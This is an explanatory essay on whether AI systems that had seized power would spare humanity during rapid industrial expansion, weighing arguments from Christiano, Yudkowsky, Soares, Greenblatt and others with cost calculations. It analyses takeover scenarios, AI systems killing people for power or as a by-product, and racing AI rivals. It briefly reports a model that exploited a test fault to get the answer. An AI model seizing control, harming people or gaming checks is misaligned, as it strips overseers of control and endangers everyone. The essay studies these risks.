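Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI system would want all the sunlight. He argues that if a company's AI were content with one solar panel in the woods, the company would consider that AI a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In 2024, OpenAI asked a model called o1 to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had the copy print the answer. Finally, an AI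 system with hundreds of separate preferences would want all the sunlight if more energy always helped it satisfy even one of them a little better.

### A trillionth part of kindness

The picture of a mind with many separate preferences also supports the best-known reply. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In a separate exchange with Soares, he estimates that humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of whatever weaker creatures exist. He thinks sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI system's resources, so a system a thousand times less kind than people would still give enough.

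The obvious weakness of this argument is that humans are the only example. Christiano accepts this but sees no reason to think humans are unusual. They evolved to be kind without anyone aiming for it, and such small amounts of kindness reduce fitness or performance too little for evolution or training to remove them. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to behave kindly towards them. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

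According to Christiano, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human development that produced kindness and concludes that a repeat is unlikely. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if ten different things can each add some kindness, other minds will probably have a few such sources of their own. The objection he takes most seriously is that evolution had little time to reshape humans after they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI system as it becomes cleverer and could train the kindness away. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a handicap during training.

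Several commenters also used the Arnault comparison to argue the opposite, noting that he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that Arnault spends money on what he cares about. But humans already have the sunlight, so they wouldn't be asking to be given something new. One sceptic answers that an advanced AI system could have a long line of AI predecessors, each with as good a case for charity as humans have.

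### How slight is slight?

"Caring slightly" can mean two things. One is Christiano's measure of kindness, the share of its resources that a mind would give up. On that measure, a power accepts a month's delay if it would give up more than 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach for Earth's sake, however much that is.

But a power might instead give Earth a fixed value in stars. Suppose it wants to maximise

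*V* = *N* + *kE*,

where *N* is the number of stars it reaches, *E* is 1 if Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the number of stars it would trade for Earth. A month's delay loses about 15 billion stars, even at the low end of Ord's range, so *k* has to be above 15 billion. A power that would give up a million stars for Earth, and no more, would overheat the planet.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI system that counts each human it kills as minus 1 point and each star it uses as plus 1,000. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, so the reader concludes that it might slow its industry to keep people alive. But 8 million stars are worth the same number of points, and a delay loses that many stars in about 23 minutes. The system would need to value human lives almost 2,000 times more highly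 to accept a month's delay.

Christiano's evidence about people fits the first meaning better, because people who become rich generally give more in absolute terms. The second meaning fits a mind that values additional stars without limit, and for such a mind a loss of one part in 66 billion can be far too large to accept.

### Concern for something else

Soares objects instead that slight concern could easily be directed at something other than living humans. In his exchange with Christiano, he says he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. When concern is very small, a slightly better use of the same resources is enough to divert it.

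*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates how such care could go wrong, without predicting any particular outcome. People who love nature might still remove malaria mosquitoes from it, and an AI system that liked humans might similarly want to alter humans. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. It might scan everyone's brain and leave the copies in a simulation, where the first to master the controls would rule forever.

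Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures you are trying to help what they want. If they hate your plan, you try another one, and he says you don't need a complete theory of their deepest wishes to avoid murdering them. Another participant adds that a helper who is unsure can leave them alone. During the exchange, Soares becomes slightly more inclined to think that an AI system might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

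Some of these strange outcomes would still keep Earth from overheating. A planet made ideal for nematodes, for example, needs oceans that don't boil. Scanned brains don't need Earth at all, and scanning them takes fewer resources than keeping the planet habitable. A power that counts a scan as survival may therefore be more dangerous to Earth than one with unusual preferences about wildlife.

Even well-aimed concern may never lead to action. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never act on priorities that are extremely small and unlike anything else they do. Someone who earned $50,000 a year and gave a cause a billionth of their concern would owe it a two-hundredth of a cent a year, too little to be worth the trouble of paying. He thinks AI systems running an enormous industrial expansion might do better, and calls a failure to act plausible but unlikely.

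Another reason to doubt that the power would accept a small delay is that it has to decide while its industry is still about the size of a planet. The delay would lose it only a billionth of what it will eventually own, but at that stage most of its factories are on Earth, so overheating Earth is not a minor issue.

### Buyers and threats

A power that didn't care about humans might still spare them because others might reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who valued humanity, or who would judge it by how it had treated its makers. Christiano also suggests that in possible worlds where humans keep control, they could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave well. A real AI system that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to be careful.

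Greenblatt gives such trades considerable weight because even a few buyers might be enough when they ask for so little. He notes that this requires the AI system to care about at least some of these possibilities. Soares considers one version of the argument, in which distant minds cooperate without ever communicating, "mumbojumbo". He does think an AI system might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. However, a buyer satisfied with stored copies would give the AI system no reason to keep Earth cool.

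An indifferent power could also see humans as a danger. A species that has built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman, replying to him, estimates that several superintelligent guards for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. Even at ten times the body's 100 watts, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. This seems to answer Soares decisively once a power is secure, but not while it is still fighting for control.

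### Rivals

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely cause of human extinction. He writes under *But why would the AI kill us?* that going a couple of days faster gains the systems hardly anything as a group, but can give one of them a much larger share.

Suppose two industries are the same size and double at the same rate. If one stops growing for exactly one doubling time, the other becomes twice as large, and stays twice as large for as long as both keep doubling. In general,

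ratio of capacities = 2^(length of the lead ÷ doubling time).

The table shows what share of the combined capacity is left for the industry that paused.

| Doubling time | Share after a 3-day pause | Share after a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.9% | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 48% | 33% |
| 10 days | 45% | 11% |
| 1 day | 11% | one billionth |

A civilisation without rivals would lose one part in 66 billion of what it would otherwise have had by waiting a month. One of two equal rivals whose industries doubled every month would lose a third from the same delay.

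Faster growth reduces how much a civilisation as a whole loses by sparing Earth, but not how much a competitor loses to a rival that uses it. In the earlier case, seven doublings have to move into space and each takes 50 per cent longer there. By the time the ruthless rival has finished its seven doublings on Earth, it has grown 128-fold and the considerate one about 25-fold. After that both grow at the slower rate, so the considerate rival has about a sixth of the total instead of half. This share is the same whether industry doubles every year or every day, because the doubling time cancels out.

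Worse, the considerate rival's sacrifice would achieve nothing, since the other would overheat Earth anyway. If both held back, each would keep its half, and with monthly doublings on Earth they would lose only one part in 19 billion to the delay.

So the rivals have strong reason to make an agreement. They could also check it fairly easily, because waste heat on that scale is visible from space. Greenblatt thinks an industrial race would be fatal only if the AI systems failed to coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by holding back. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that the AI systems might instead agree to divide up the universe and forget to include humanity. But if even one of them wanted Earth kept cool, the others would have little reason to refuse, as long as everyone accepted the same limit.

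Soares expects little of this to matter because he thinks a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive lead. That would remove the pressure of the race and any rival that might have argued on Earth's behalf.

### Neighbours among the galaxies

A civilisation that had resolved its internal conflicts might still have rivals elsewhere. In 2021 Robin Hanson and colleagues modelled "grabby aliens", civilisations that spread at a large fraction of light speed and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. The model is meant to explain why humans have appeared so early, when many stars will shine for trillions of years. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise much later. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200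 million to 2 billion years.

With Ord's density of galaxies, territories of that size have radii between about 300 million and 2 billion light years. Their borders are far inside the event horizon, so on this model neighbours would take the distant galaxies long before expansion carried those galaxies out of reach.

A delay then loses territory in a different way. If two civilisations approach each other at nearly the speed of light and one starts a year late, they meet half a light year closer to its home. If it has neighbours on every side,

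relative loss per year = 3 × 0.5/*R*,

where *R* is the radius of its territory in light years. For these radii, that is between one part in 200 million and one part in 1.3 billion, or roughly 4 to 28 times the loss from cosmic expansion. A month's delay would still lose less than one part in 2 billion.

A head start between expanding civilisations remains a fixed distance, which matters less as their territories grow, whereas in an industrial race it keeps multiplying for as long as growth lasts. Delay also loses fewer galaxies than it would without aliens, one for every 44 to 2,000 years instead of three for every year. Aliens would occupy those galaxies, so someone who holds the total view would count them as lost only to the extent that the aliens made worse use of them. Competition with aliens is therefore a weak reason to ruin Earth, even if the model is right, and the argument depends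 on a good deal of inference from when humanity appeared.

### Impatience

A power with no rivals might simply prefer to have things sooner. Economists describe this with a discount rate *r*, the fraction by which a good loses value for each year that one has to wait. A delay of *t* years then costs

1 − e^(−*rt*) ≈ *rt*

of the value of everything it postpones. The table compares this with the galaxies lost in a month.

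| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay | Compared with the share of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 5.5 billion | 1 part in 66 billion | equal |
| 0.0012% | 1 part in a million | 66,000 times |
| 1% | 0.08% | 55 million times |
| 10% | 0.8% | 550 million times |

Greenblatt says that slight concern for humans would no longer be enough if a month's delay lost the AI system much more than one part in a million. An AI system that discounted the future by only 0.0012 per cent a year would lose one part in a million from a month's delay. An investor with the same discount rate would lend a million dollars for $12 a year in interest.

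A power that discounts future benefits might be in a great hurry, but not because galaxies are going out of reach. Even a very low discount rate makes the galaxies at the edge of reach practically worthless. At 1 per cent a year, half the value of a steady stream of benefits comes from the next 70 years, so only the Sun and perhaps a few nearby stars count. The power would be just as eager to overheat Earth if the universe weren't expanding.

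An impatient power would also be willing to build. Investment is worthwhile as long as industry grows faster than the discount rate, so if factories doubled every year, even a power that discounted the future by 50 per cent a year would rather build more of them than stop and enjoy what it had. Danger from rivals can give even a patient power a reason to hurry. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, it would have the same reason to hurry as if it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year.

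Greenblatt gives two reasons why impatience may be less of a threat than it looks. An impatient AI system has less to gain from taking over, especially if the takeover is slow. It is also more likely to accept a deal from humans, who can offer something now.

### Solar panels on farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of everyone, or nearly everyone, by who, if anyone, intends it. In the first scenario, which nobody intends, AI systems take over business correspondence and humanoid robots become common. Some countries give robots legal rights, and by 2030 robots work for themselves, earn most of the money and buy most of the goods. Humans become a small minority of customers and voters.

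Then, in one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they have no money or votes, and machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility that people can prevent, not as a forecast.

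The economics are plausible up to a point. A hectare of solar farm can produce very roughly 900 megawatt-hours a year, worth $27,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour, while a good wheat harvest from the same hectare might sell for $1,500. Farmland survives today because panels are expensive and demand for electricity is limited. An economy of self-copying machines could weaken both limits. Normally, as farmland became scarce, food prices would rise until farming was profitable again, but this only works if hungry people can afford the higher prices.

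The machines would gain very little by covering cropland with solar panels. Crops cover about a tenth of the world's land, and leaving it alone would make a solar industry smaller by about 0.15 of a doubling. If each doubling takes half a month longer in space, the delay would be a little over two days, which would lose about one part in 900 billion of the affectable universe. No one in the scenario weighs this loss against eight billion lives. Each landowner compares the income from panels with the income from wheat, and nobody powerful objects.

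Two details in the scenario are hard to reconcile with its ending. The robots pledge to give their earnings to charity, and feeding humanity would cost them very little. When machines kill protesters as pests, somebody has presumably chosen to kill, though perhaps not to kill everyone. The scenario works best as a warning about people losing their income and their votes, because slight concern for humans helps only if whoever makes the decision has it.

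### Greenblatt's odds and Levin's

Greenblatt gives rough estimates for this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. They assume that misaligned AI systems (ones that seriously defy their developers' intentions) have already seized effectively all power. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's judgement.

He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care about humans or because of trade. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, an industrial race or neglect. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 85 per cent times 80 per cent, or 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70. He then raises the odds of survival somewhat, because the motive might be large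 or the AI systems might not want rapid growth. This leaves a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

Besides industrial expansion, he considers the danger that AI systems might kill people to win or keep power, or because they actively wanted to. With these dangers included, he expects about half of all people to die on average, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

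The 85 per cent estimate matters most and is also the most disputed. The reader who proposed the points system puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and expects most of that to come from dealings with aliens. If we use 15 per cent in Greenblatt's first step and change nothing else, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68 to 12 per cent.

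John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AI systems take over. He thinks either almost everyone would live or almost everyone would die, because people who saw the oceans heating up would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die only as a by-product, the system would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid boiling the survivors. Levin considers that combination unlikely.

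He also doubts that a rogue AI system would calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing humans. He argues that when present-day systems defy people, they tend to be hallucinating or playing a malicious character. If their successors fail in the same way, they could destroy Earth even if they lost a great deal by doing so, and the small loss from waiting would not affect what they did.
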